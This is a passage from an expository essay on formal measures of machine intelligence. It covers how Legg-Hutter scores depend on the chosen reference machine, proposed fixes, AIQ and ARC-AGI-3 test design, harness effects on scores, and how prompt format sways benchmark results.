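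This is a good argument for some bias towards simplicity, but it doesn't settle which language to measure simplicity in. Lattimore and Hutter call their bias universal because it favours no class of structured problems over another, but they measure structure on an arbitrary reference machine. Hibbard questioned whether a test should favour simplicity. He argued that Occam's razor is a reason to prefer simple answers, whereas the programs in the Legg-Hutter measure are questions, and longer programs are harder questions. The weights must eventually shrink if the list of environments is infinite, but a finite test could give the most weight to its most complicated environments.

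### Averaging over all machines

If no single machine is special, a tester could average over all of them, but each machine would need a weight. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to derive the weights from how easily machines imitate each other. His idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate, so they should get little weight. For example, he takes an ordinary machine and a string s of a million coin tosses, and builds a contrived machine that prints s when given the program 0. If a program begins with 1, the contrived machine runs the rest of it as the ordinary machine would, so it needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary machine. The ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate the contrived one, because it needs a full copy of s.

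To turn this into numbers, Müller considered a universal machine reading random bits. After each bit, the machine treats the rest of its input as some other machine would treat a whole input, so each bit is a step from one machine to another. (If one of the two possible steps leads to a machine that isn't universal, the walk takes the other.) If the walk settles down, it spends a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run. Müller wanted to use these shares, called a stationary distribution, as the weights. Suppose there were only two machines, and the walk moved from the ordinary one to the contrived one with probability 1/1,000 and back with probability 1/2. Moves in the two directions would have to balance in the long run, so the ordinary machine would get 500 times the weight of the contrived one.

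Over the set of all universal machines, the walk never settles into a stable distribution. Müller constructs an endless series of machines in which the first reads one bit, the second reads two, and so on. If a machine in the series reads only zeros, it behaves like an ordinary machine from then on. Otherwise it behaves like the next machine in the series. The chance of leaving the series halves at every stage, so a walk that enters it never leaves with probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.29. Sooner or later the walk enters the series and stays there, so the long-run share of every machine is zero.

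Müller's second proof shows more clearly why the plan fails. A machine could work exactly like the ordinary one, except that it prints s when the ordinary machine would print 0, and 0 when the ordinary machine would print s. This renamed machine can print the million coin tosses with a tiny program. Yet the two machines need equally many bits to imitate each other, and apart from the renaming, they have the same relations to all the other machines. Weights derived from the pattern of imitation must therefore be the same for both. There are infinitely many such renamings, so each string would need the same probability as infinitely many others, and that probability could only be zero.

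A smaller set of machines can have a stationary distribution. In one of Müller's examples, every machine in the set resets to one fixed machine whenever a certain word appears in its input, so the walk keeps returning to that machine. But someone has to choose the word and the fixed machine, and renaming the outputs of the whole set produces another set that works equally well. A note on the Alignment Forum, *stationary algorithmic probability*, reports that changing the probabilities of the steps doesn't make the idea work either, if renaming leaves those probabilities unchanged. One commenter objected that this condition is too strict, because the world needn't look the same from a perverse machine. Without the condition, the walk could have a stationary distribution if it returned from every machine to a chosen one, but the tester would again have to choose that machine.

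Müller concluded that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because any description of the world must first assign strings to things. A physicist describing a box of gas can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and the complexity of each state of the gas depends on that order. Müller's theorems cover only the random walk. He argues for the wider conclusion informally, and someone could still answer him by showing that one assignment of strings is better than the rest.

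### Short interpreters and small machines

A less ambitious plan is to allow only reference machines that are close to a chosen machine U. Another machine V is allowed only if U and V can each run the other's programs using an interpreter of at most c bits, where c is a fixed limit. If U is an ordinary machine, this excludes both of Müller's odd machines, since U would need about a million bits to imitate either. Translating between any two allowed machines by way of U takes at most 2c bits, so an agent's scores on them differ by a factor of at most 2^(2c).

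The limit measures distance from U but doesn't justify starting from U. A tester who started from the renamed machine could apply the same rule, accept the machines close to that one and exclude the ordinary ones. Both sets of machines would be consistent, and each tester would regard the other's as contrived. The limit would also have to be very tight to fix the rankings, because two bits can be enough to reverse one. Any limit loose enough to admit several ordinary programming languages would permit reversals.

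Legg and Hutter themselves suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine. Taken to its extreme, this would select the smallest universal machine. It would rule out a machine built around a million coin tosses, because the machine's description would have to contain them. But which machine is smallest depends on how size is measured. A designer can often reduce the number of states in a Turing machine by giving it more tape symbols, so counting states and counting symbols can select different machines. Counting the bits in a machine's description instead requires a choice of description language. Müller adds that even a fully specified Turing machine leaves open how to read the output from its tape. And whichever machine was selected, the environments with the shortest programs on it would owe their large weights to accidents of its design. Legg and Veness accepted such accidents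 when they based a practical test on BF, a programming language with eight commands.

### Symmetry between rewards and punishments

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, did not try to single out one machine. They asked what properties a fair machine should have. They allow rewards between −1 and 1, so that environments can punish agents as well as reward them. Every environment then has a mirror image in which all rewards have the opposite sign. Every agent also has a mirror image, which reacts to each reward as the original would react to the corresponding punishment. When an agent's mirror image meets an environment's mirror image, the total reward is exactly the negative of what the originals would produce. Now suppose that on some machine the shortest program for each environment is as long as the shortest program for its mirror image.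 The two then have equal weights, and summing over all environments gives

Υ(mirror image of π) = −Υ(π).

An agent that ignores rewards is its own mirror image. Its score must equal its own negative, so it is 0.

This rules out some of the absurd results that Leike and Hutter found, such as a high score for an agent that always does nothing. The tester can still give a large weight to an environment that rewards doing nothing, but on a symmetric machine its mirror image has the same weight and punishes doing nothing equally, so the agent's scores in the two cancel out.

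Alexander and Hutter can turn any reference machine into a symmetric one, given a suitable encoding of histories. They add a keyword, POS or NEG, at the start of every program. If the keyword is POS, the machine runs the rest of the program as before, and if it is NEG, the machine also reverses all the rewards.

Because the construction works for any machine, the symmetry condition leaves most of the choice of machine open. Agents X and Y, for example, ranked differently depending on whether environment A or environment B had the shorter program. If both agents can tell from early rewards whether they are in an environment or its mirror image, and do equally well in either, their scores don't change. The keyword adds one bit to each program, which halves each weight, but each environment now counts twice. X therefore still leads on the machine that favours A, and Y on the one that favours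 B, even though both machines are now symmetric.

The same method can produce a machine on which renaming actions, such as swapping "left" and "right", leaves the complexity of every environment unchanged. Müller's objection does not apply here because an agent has only a finite number of actions, so the weight can be divided equally among all the possible renamings, which would be impossible if there were infinitely many.

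Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, showed that the symmetry follows from a requirement that looks weaker, that an agent and its mirror image never have the same score unless that score is 0. An agent that tosses a coin once, at the start, and then acts throughout as either π or π's mirror image shows why. Its own mirror image does the same with heads and tails exchanged, so the two have the same score, which must be 0. That score is also the average of the scores of π and π's mirror image, so one of these must be the negative of the other.

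Alexander and Hutter regard the absolute value of Υ as just as valid a measure as Υ itself, because a student who gets every answer wrong on a true-false test must know as much as one who gets every answer right. The absolute value measures an agent's ability to push rewards to an extreme in either direction. An agent that reliably seeks out punishment therefore scores near the bottom on Υ and near the top on its absolute value, even when both use the same symmetric machine.

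### Treating environments as voters

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) compares agents without weighting environments. He treats each environment as a voter that supports whichever of two agents earns more reward there, and asks which sets of voters should be able to decide the result. Suppose a voting rule meets two mild conditions, that unanimous preferences prevail and that the group's choice between two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that if the number of voters is finite, any such rule makes one voter a dictator. With infinitely many voters there are other solutions, which correspond to free ultrafilters.

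An ultrafilter is a collection of winning sets of voters. The empty set doesn't win, any set that contains a winning set also wins, and the voters common to any two winning sets also form a winning set. If the voters divide into two camps, exactly one camp wins. The ultrafilter is free if no voter wins alone. It follows that no finite group wins either, so a tester could not rig the comparison by promoting one environment. In universal intelligence, by contrast, a finite number of environments determines nearly all of the score.

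The rules for ultrafilters do not settle close comparisons. If the environments are numbered, and A earns more in all the even-numbered ones and B in all the odd-numbered ones, then A wins under some free ultrafilters and B wins under the others. Keeping the same ultrafilter but swapping each odd-numbered environment with the next one on the list also reverses the result. No one can run the comparison, because free ultrafilters exist but it is impossible to exhibit one. The method also ignores the size of each win and only ranks agents, so a regulator could not use it to tell whether an agent has passed a certain level.

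Alexander avoided a dictator because no single deterministic environment can measure intelligence. Whatever an agent earns there, another could earn by repeating a recording of its actions. Alexander and colleagues later proved that, under weak technical conditions, every weighted measure equals performance in one particular environment, up to a constant factor. The two results are compatible because that environment involves chance, so actions recorded in one run may fail in the next. Choosing a set of weights still amounts to appointing a single, very complicated environment as dictator.

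### Physical reference machines

Müller assumes that no encoding is more natural than the others. In *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, Özkural (2015) replies that physics supplies one that is. He takes the universe as the reference machine and defines the complexity of a message as the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it. His prior makes the probability of a device of volume V proportional to e^(−λV), where λ sets how quickly probability falls with volume. He also expects many of the awkward constants in the theory of program length to shrink or disappear, because they come from the code that joins programs together, which physical devices don't need.

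This approach avoids choosing a machine but requires other choices. One is the value of λ. If it is 1, a device that is ten units larger than another is about 22,000 times less probable, but if it is 0.01, the larger device is only about 10% less probable. Özkural calls 1 the unbiased choice but allows that physics may favour a smaller value. He also proposes six alternatives to volume, based on the energy or action (energy multiplied by time) needed to run a device, to build it, or both, and these may not rank devices in the same order. Defining what it means to emit a message also involves a choice. In his example, a sensor reads each frequency of light as a different symbol, and someone has to decide which frequency stands for which symbol, which brings back Müller's renaming problem.

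Özkural acknowledges that the universe is a computer of the lowest possible level, and that science doesn't yet have a complete description of it. Solving problems at human scale would require a memory bank of prior knowledge about them. Solomonoff had found a similar objective device but dismissed it because it contained no prior knowledge, which he thought any hard problem requires. Whoever chooses the contents of the memory bank again chooses what counts as simple. Özkural designed the proposal for prediction, where the choice of machine does limited harm anyway. Using it to weight the environments in a test of agents would require further definitions.

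Hibbard's more practical proposal is to write the environments in an ordinary numerical programming language. Actions and observations would be numbers, as rewards already are. Programs would have a fixed amount of memory and both a minimum and a maximum length. The minimum length would keep a few tiny programs from dominating the score, as the 1-bit program did on the machine he rigged.

Hibbard uses numbers because agents learn by noticing similarities. Pressing a car's accelerator slightly harder usually makes the car go slightly faster, so a driver can predict the effect of a position never tried before. If the positions were unrelated symbols, "slightly harder" would have no meaning. Short numerical programs tend to produce environments that are smooth in this way, which deliberately biases the test towards environments like the physical world. This is a better reason for a bias than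 most, but it applies to many numerical languages, and the tester still has to choose the limits on program length. Hibbard wrote that the definition of intelligence ultimately depends on the intuition people develop by using their minds in the physical world.

### Giving up a single weighting

Some researchers accept that there are many reasonable weightings. Alexander and Hutter suggest that the score's dependence on the choice of machine could be an advantage, because it reflects the existence of many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, a tester would choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. Hibbard built the same kind of machine to show how badly the measure can go wrong, but here the tester states the machine's purpose. Two testers with different machines then don't contradict each other, because they are measuring different things. However,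 neither can claim to have measured intelligence in general, and almost any agent will come first in some kind of intelligence.

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) objects to ascribing intelligence to software at all. A program has no effect on the world until something interprets it. If f₁ is the program, f₂ the interpreter and f₃ the world, performance depends on f₃(f₂(f₁)), so the same program can do well with one interpreter and badly with another. Any claim about the intelligence of f₁ alone is therefore subjective. Bennett calls the view that software can be intelligent in itself computational dualism, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. He regards Leike and Hutter's results on AIXI as a symptom of this view.

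The argument applies to AIXI, which interprets its experience through a reference machine. It is weaker against the Legg-Hutter score, which depends only on an agent's policy, because the program and interpreter together already determine that policy. Fixing a system's hardware and software would therefore answer Bennett's objection but leave the weights of the environments as arbitrary as before.

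Bennett's alternative describes tasks as sets of statements about the world, written in some vocabulary. Among the policies that fit the known examples, it selects the weakest, the one compatible with the largest number of further statements. He proves this choice optimal if all tasks in the vocabulary are equally likely. He assumes they are because anything else would imply that the environment is biased towards some goals. But the counts depend on the vocabulary. If a vocabulary containing "rain" and "dry" gains "drizzle" and "downpour" as two kinds of rain, a policy consisting only of "rain" has three completions, since it can stay as it is or take on either detail, while "dry" has one. If the vocabulary instead distinguished two kinds of dry weather, "dry" would be the weaker policy. Bennett lets a system's physical embodiment determine its vocabulary, and derives his upper bound on intelligence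 from a vocabulary of every possible statement. He concedes that no real system can reach that bound.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) treats the dispute over weights as part of a larger one between realists and pluralists. Realists hold that intelligence is a single capacity on which all systems can in principle be compared. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to a context, with no common scale. The paper classes the Legg-Hutter score as realist because adding up weighted rewards presupposes that the environments are comparable. Desert ants, for instance, find their way home by keeping track of distance and direction, which works in featureless terrain but would fail in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. A pluralist would say that no weighting of deserts and forests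 can show whether the ant is more intelligent than an animal that navigates by landmarks. The paper acknowledges that pluralism has a problem too, because if every strategy that suits its own surroundings counts as intelligent, nearly every surviving species qualifies and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

Legg and Hutter, who invented the score, are among the researchers behind *From AGI to ASI* (2026). The report uses the score to give some formal grounding to the terms "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), for a system about as capable as a median human, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI), for one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. It states that this use is not literal. It suggests that anyone who finds the class of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest, either by excluding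 the others or by giving them less weight. Excluding them would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so the milder option is to reduce their weight by choosing a different reference machine. The report also concedes that the choice of machine may matter in practice. It tentatively suggests collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it, though someone would still have to decide which sources are interesting.

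*From AGI to ASI* sets no exact score for either level, arguing that intelligence is a continuum and the two levels are far apart on it. This is reasonable for comparing the two levels, because a system that outperforms another at virtually every task of human interest will be ahead under any weighting concentrated on those tasks. But the paper also predicts that real systems will have jagged profiles, well above human level at some tasks and below it at others, and the ranking of two such systems can depend on the weights.

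## Tests that sample environments from a programming language

No program can compute universal intelligence, but a tester can estimate it by generating random programs in some language and running an agent in the environments they define. Legg and Veness built such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and called its score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Researchers could then change the language and see whether the ranking of agents changed.

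The reference machine is BF, a language with eight commands. A BF program works on a tape of cells that each hold a number. Two commands move along the tape, two raise or lower the current cell by one, one reads an input, one writes an output, and two mark the start and end of a loop that repeats until the current cell is zero. Legg and Veness added a command that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. The test works like this:

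1. Draw random symbols until the marker that ends a program comes up.
2. Discard the program if it has no command to read or none to write, or if it runs for more than 1,000 steps in any round.
3. In each round, put the agent's latest action on the input tape, followed by its earlier ones, and run the program. The first output is the reward and the second is the observation.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, run the same program again with every reward reversed.
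5. Repeat this for thousands of programs and average the rewards.

In BF, a comma reads an input and a full stop writes an output, so the two-symbol program ",." copies the agent's action into the reward. In the standard version, each cell holds one of five symbols, 0 to 4, and the test rescales rewards to run from −100 to 100. An agent that always chooses action 4 then earns 100 in every round. In the run with reversed rewards it earns −100 in every round, so its average over the two runs is 0. To score well in both runs, an agent has to learn which actions bring high rewards. Ten years later, Alexander and Hutter used the same reversal, through the keywords POS and NEG, to make a reference machine symmetric.

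### Why a plain average is already weighted

The procedure never multiplies anything by 2^(−K), because the sampling itself favours short programs. A fair coin produces a particular 10-bit program once in 1,024 tries on average, and a particular 11-bit program half as often. Before any discards, the average over many draws therefore approaches

Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) · V(π, p), summed over all programs p,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits and V(π, p) is the agent's expected reward in the environment that p defines. Every program for an environment adds to its weight here, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the shortest. An environment with a 3-bit program and a 5-bit program has a weight of 1/8 + 1/32, or about 0.156, instead of 0.125. In return, the tester never has to search for shortest programs, which would be hopeless for most of the environments in the test.

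Sampling sets the weights only after the tester has chosen a language, and the tester has several other choices to make. Discarding programs removes some environments entirely and shifts their weight to the rest. About 90% of programs finish within the time limit, so that rule removes relatively few, but the tester still has to pick the limit. The requirement to read and write is cruder, because a program can contain a write command that never runs. *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016) gives an example of an environment whose only write command is inside a loop that the program skips if the current cell is zero. If each round starts with a blank tape, this program never writes anything, and the agent's actions make no difference.

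The number of symbols sets both the number of actions and the possible rewards. An agent that guesses at random between two symbols finds the better action half the time, but an agent with twenty symbols has to find the best of twenty actions, and each observation can take more values. Legg and Veness also replaced the cap on total reward with a fixed number of undiscounted rounds, because discounting would have given the least weight to the later rounds, when an agent has learned the most.

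Short programs account for much of the score. When Legg and Veness generated 200,000 acceptable programs, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer. They found programs with fewer than five symbols not very interesting, while many with thirty seemed incomprehensible to them. To get precise estimates sooner, they tested more programs of 20 to 40 symbols, then corrected the final score so that short programs kept their share of it.

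### The 2011 experiment

Legg and Veness tested six agents. Random acts at random. Freq keeps the average reward for each action and usually picks the action with the highest average, ignoring its observations. Q(0) uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will lead to after a given observation. Q(λ) extends this by passing credit for a reward back to earlier actions, and HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

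All the agents except MC-AIXI, which was much slower to run, faced 10,000 sampled programs in each test. After 100,000 rounds per program, the order from worst to best was Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness had expected. In shorter runs, every learning agent scored lower because it had less time to learn. The other agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI lost its lead. Legg and Veness suggested that its complex model learned slowly but was the most powerful in the end, and their first attempts to fix this failed. So even with the same programming language, episode length determined which agent came first.

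Legg and Veness then varied the machine by trying tapes with 2, 10 and 20 symbols, giving observations more cells, swapping the order of reward and observation in the output, and raising the time limit. These minor modifications left their results qualitatively unchanged, although agents learned more slowly with more actions or observations. They still regarded BF as a single data point.

### A replication that partly disagreed

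Ondřej Vadinský repeated the experiment with newly sampled programs. *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) reports that his results for Freq and the three Q-learning agents matched the originals well, but those for MC-AIXI did not. His 2016 slides give the differences on the standard five-symbol machine. The other four agents' scores were within 1.4 points of the originals at every episode length. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than in the original at 1,000 rounds and 4.3 points lower at 100,000, each with a margin of error of 1.8. The order of the agents' best scores stayed the same. Vadinský did not know which settings Legg and Veness had used for MC-AIXI, so his version may have been a different agent in practice.

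Those settings strongly affect MC-AIXI's score. Vadinský tried 840 combinations of them at 100,000 rounds, and the average score was 47.5. Versions that planned only one step ahead averaged 39.8, and those that planned further averaged 49.5. The worst group in his analysis averaged 26.8 and the best 51.9. A single AIQ for MC-AIXI therefore depends on the configuration the tester chose, and a careless choice could put it below much simpler agents.

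Vadinský's results disagreed more clearly with the original when he changed the number of symbols. He ran the same five configurations of each agent on machines with 2, 5, 10 and 20 symbols. Every agent except Freq scored lower as the number of symbols grew, MC-AIXI's score fell most, and the order of the agents changed. Longer observations had little effect on any agent except MC-AIXI. He suggested that the configurations might have been tuned too closely to the five-symbol machine, and that retuning could restore the original order. If so, the ranking would be robust only when testers search for good settings on every machine, which Vadinský notes takes a lot of computing.

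### What one machine shows about others

The stable part of the ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the agents are closely related. Q(0) is Q(λ) with λ set to 0, so if a tester includes that setting when searching for the best ones, the best Q(λ) should do at least as well as the best Q(0) on any machine, apart from sampling error. Their order on BF is therefore little evidence of whether two agents with different strengths would keep their order on other machines. MC-AIXI works least like the other agents, and its results were also the least stable.

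The variants were also closely related. All of them kept BF's commands, so a program that was short on one was short on the others, although it might behave slightly differently with more symbols. The reversals in the theory come from languages in which different environments have short programs. Legg and Veness pointed out that a machine resembling Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. Neither the 2011 variants nor Vadinský's test this kind of change.

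A sensible order from the first machine tried is evidence against the view that sensible machines are extremely rare. But even if half of all natural languages gave a different order, the first one tried would still have an even chance of giving the expected order. Agreement among ten independently chosen languages would be much stronger evidence, because under the same assumption all ten would give the expected order only once in 1,024 attempts. No sample of ordinary machines can rule out Hibbard's worst case, which relies on a contrived one.

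Later work has expanded the range of agents more than the range of machines. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) applied the test to two neural-network agents, again using BF with five symbols. With enough training, these agents reached about the same maximum AIQ as Q-learning, but in short runs the differences were large. In a survey, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), Vadinský judged the AIQ test the best practical candidate for measuring general intelligence, despite its known limits.

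A second machine is already available from an older test, the C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998. The C-test generates sequences of symbols with a very simple machine that has three registers instead of a tape. Sorting the sequences by complexity required searching for short programs, and according to Legg and Veness, it took more than 2 trillion program runs to establish the complexity of one 15-symbol program. The C-test also leaves out exploration, because the test taker only sees sequences and cannot act. Legg and Veness thought that adding input and output commands to the machine would be easy, and that it would be interesting to see how AIQ behaved on it. The same agents could then be tested in environments from two languages with different commands.

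Another group gave up universal languages. *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) describes a project to build formal intelligence tests that a wide range of subjects could take. In the project's 2011 experiments, each environment had only three, six or nine states, with random connections between them, and the reward moved through the states along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing a description of each environment with gzip, an ordinary file compressor. This makes complexity easy to compute, but it introduces two new encodings, the format of the description and the patterns that gzip recognises.

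In these environments, humans did no better than tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table with an entry for each action in each state. Legg and Veness suspected that this was because the environments' simple random structure suits algorithms better than people. With nine states, the table is small enough to fill in quickly. The random connections between states also lack the similarities that Hibbard's driver relies on. A score that puts humans level with such a simple algorithm may be correct for these environments, but it is hard to accept as a comparison of general intelligence.

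### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* takes human abilities as the starting point. Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. In simplified notation, his formula is

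I = average over tasks T of [ w_T · Σ p_C · G / (P + E) ], where the sum is over curricula C.

A curriculum C is a sequence of training situations that brings the system to the required level of skill, and p_C is its probability. G is the generalisation difficulty, meaning the share of the task's shortest solution that the best solution to the training situations doesn't already provide. P is the share of the solution the system had from the start, and E is the share it gained from experience. Suppose two systems reach the same final skill on the same task, with G at 0.4 and P at 0.2 for both. If E is 0.2 for one and 0.6 for the other, they score 1.0 and 0.5.

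Chollet's measure explicitly requires someone to choose the range of tasks, the value w_T of each one and the probabilities of the curricula. It also depends on the encoding, though less visibly, because it measures G, P and E by program length, which requires a reference machine. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the choice of machine matters most for short solutions. Suppose a solution takes 100 bits and the training situations leave 20 of them to work out, so G is 0.2. If another machine raises the 20 bits to 50 but keeps the full solution at 100, G becomes 0.5. For a solution of 100,000 bits with 20,000 left to work out, the same 30-bit increase moves G from 0.2 to 0.2003.

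G is the same for every system that faces a given task and curriculum, so it acts as an extra task weight. Two testers who agree on w_T can still weight tasks differently if they measure program length in different languages. Chollet's formula also gives more weight to tasks that require more generalisation, whereas Legg and Hutter's gives more weight to environments with short descriptions, whether or not there is anything to learn in them.

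### How ARC-AGI-3 chooses its environments

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly either. His practical substitute is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one into the other. The newest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), replaces the fixed puzzles with small turn-based games. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell, but it isn't told the rules or the goal.

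The foundation employed game designers, whereas Legg and Veness sampled programs at random. The designers could use only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the persistence of objects, basic geometry, simple physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. They could not use numbers, letters or cultural symbols. These limits were meant to keep P roughly equal for humans and machines. Ten members of the public then tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished it. Except in the introductory levels, random play was supposed to succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Of the 135 resulting games, 25 are public, 55 are for testing models through their developers' services and 55 are for a competition.

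The foundation also uses program length to test whether games are novel. It considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as separate solutions to both. This keeps near-copies from giving one kind of problem extra weight. But program length depends on the language. A language with a ready-made command for a mechanism the games share makes both solutions shorter, and could make their remaining differences look larger.

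The designers can't fully control P, because a model's training data may contain similar tasks. The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt didn't include it. The foundation therefore made ARC-AGI-3's private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

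The foundation scores each level by dividing a good human player's number of actions by the agent's, limiting the ratio to 1.15 and squaring it. An agent that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets 1% for that level. In a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first, and a cap prevents efficient play on some levels from making up for failure on others. The final score is the average over all games. Time spent thinking between actions doesn't affect the score, so an agent that reasons for an hour before each action can score as well as one that acts at once.

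Squaring can change which of two agents ranks higher. Suppose one finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the human, and another matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck. The first scores 25% and the second scores 40%. Without squaring, the first would score 50% and the second still 40%. The foundation chose to square because it thought half credit was too generous for an agent that needed twice as many actions. This is a reasonable view of efficiency, but a tester who cares more about whether an agent can finish would choose differently.

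### The same models with different memories

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Small systems have also improved. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for a system built on an open model, running without internet access on a single graphics card.

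These scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model remembers between moves. At first the foundation refused to use any special harness for official scores. It had seen a hand-built one raise Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and leave it at 0% on another. In July, OpenAI argued that the official setup was holding its models back. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two general settings, one that kept the model's earlier reasoning and one that condensed long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply that setups made for the benchmark were off limits but general settings available to all users were fair.

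ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The table lists the figures from ARC Prize's pages alongside Standard scores for three other models from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

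| Model | Highest score from ARC Prize | Score with the Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the highest scores and Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard scores, although the benchmark and scoring rule are the same. All four models would reach a capability threshold of 75% on their highest scores, but only Claude Fable 5.2 would reach it on the Standard scores. Bennett's point that a program's performance depends on its interpreter applies here because a model's score depends on its harness. A regulator would therefore have to decide which harness represents the model that people will use. If users get the settings that preserve reasoning, the Standard score understates what they can do with the model.

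The choice of ARC-AGI version can affect a score more than the harness does. ARC Prize lists Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small at 96.5% on the first version, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third. The foundation designs each version to measure the remaining gap between AI and human learning, so the tasks change as models improve. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

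## How the format of a task changes a model's score

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. The harness, which many researchers call a scaffold, is one of four layers of format that a tester can vary while keeping the task fixed. The others are the wording and layout of the prompt, the answer format the scorer accepts, and the representation of the content (the same puzzle can appear as rows of digits or as a picture). These layers are hard to vary one at a time. For example, rewording the prompt often changes how the model phrases its answer.

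### Wording and layout

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied prompt details such as separators, capitalization and spacing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that these variations changed the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread was 56 points, but the median spread over 53 tasks was 6.4. A review, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), cites a later experiment with 20 models in which paraphrasing the instructions also changed the models' ranking.

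Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and compared two scoring methods. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability, whatever the model would have written. The other method shows a second language model the question, the correct answer and the response, and asks it whether the response matches the correct answer.

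On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the rigid method gave Google's Gemma-2 scores from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when a language model judged the answers. Using the judge also made the ranking of models more consistent. Hua and colleagues compared the order of four open models under different templates, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of four lowers the figure to 0.8, so most pairs of templates must have given exactly the same order.

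Scoring doesn't explain all of the effect of format. On GPQA Diamond, a harder set of science questions, the judge raised the same figure only from 0.15 to 0.50. People also marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of these questions under all 12 templates. On 48% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. An average over many questions can hide this, because gains on some cancel losses on others, but for a user who asks a single question, the format can determine whether the answer is right.

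The newest model in the experiment, GPT-4.1-mini from April 2025, averaged 96% on ARC-Challenge with a standard deviation of half a point. Its scores varied far less than LLaMA-2's, although a model that answers nearly everything correctly has little room to vary. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found that models still differ sharply in how much format affects their scores. It tested four models on seven tasks, wrapping each question in five ways meant to change only the output format, and padded the prompts to equal length to rule out length as an explanation. Across 140,000 responses, accuracy depended strongly on whether the scoring software could find an answer in the response.

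### The form of the answer

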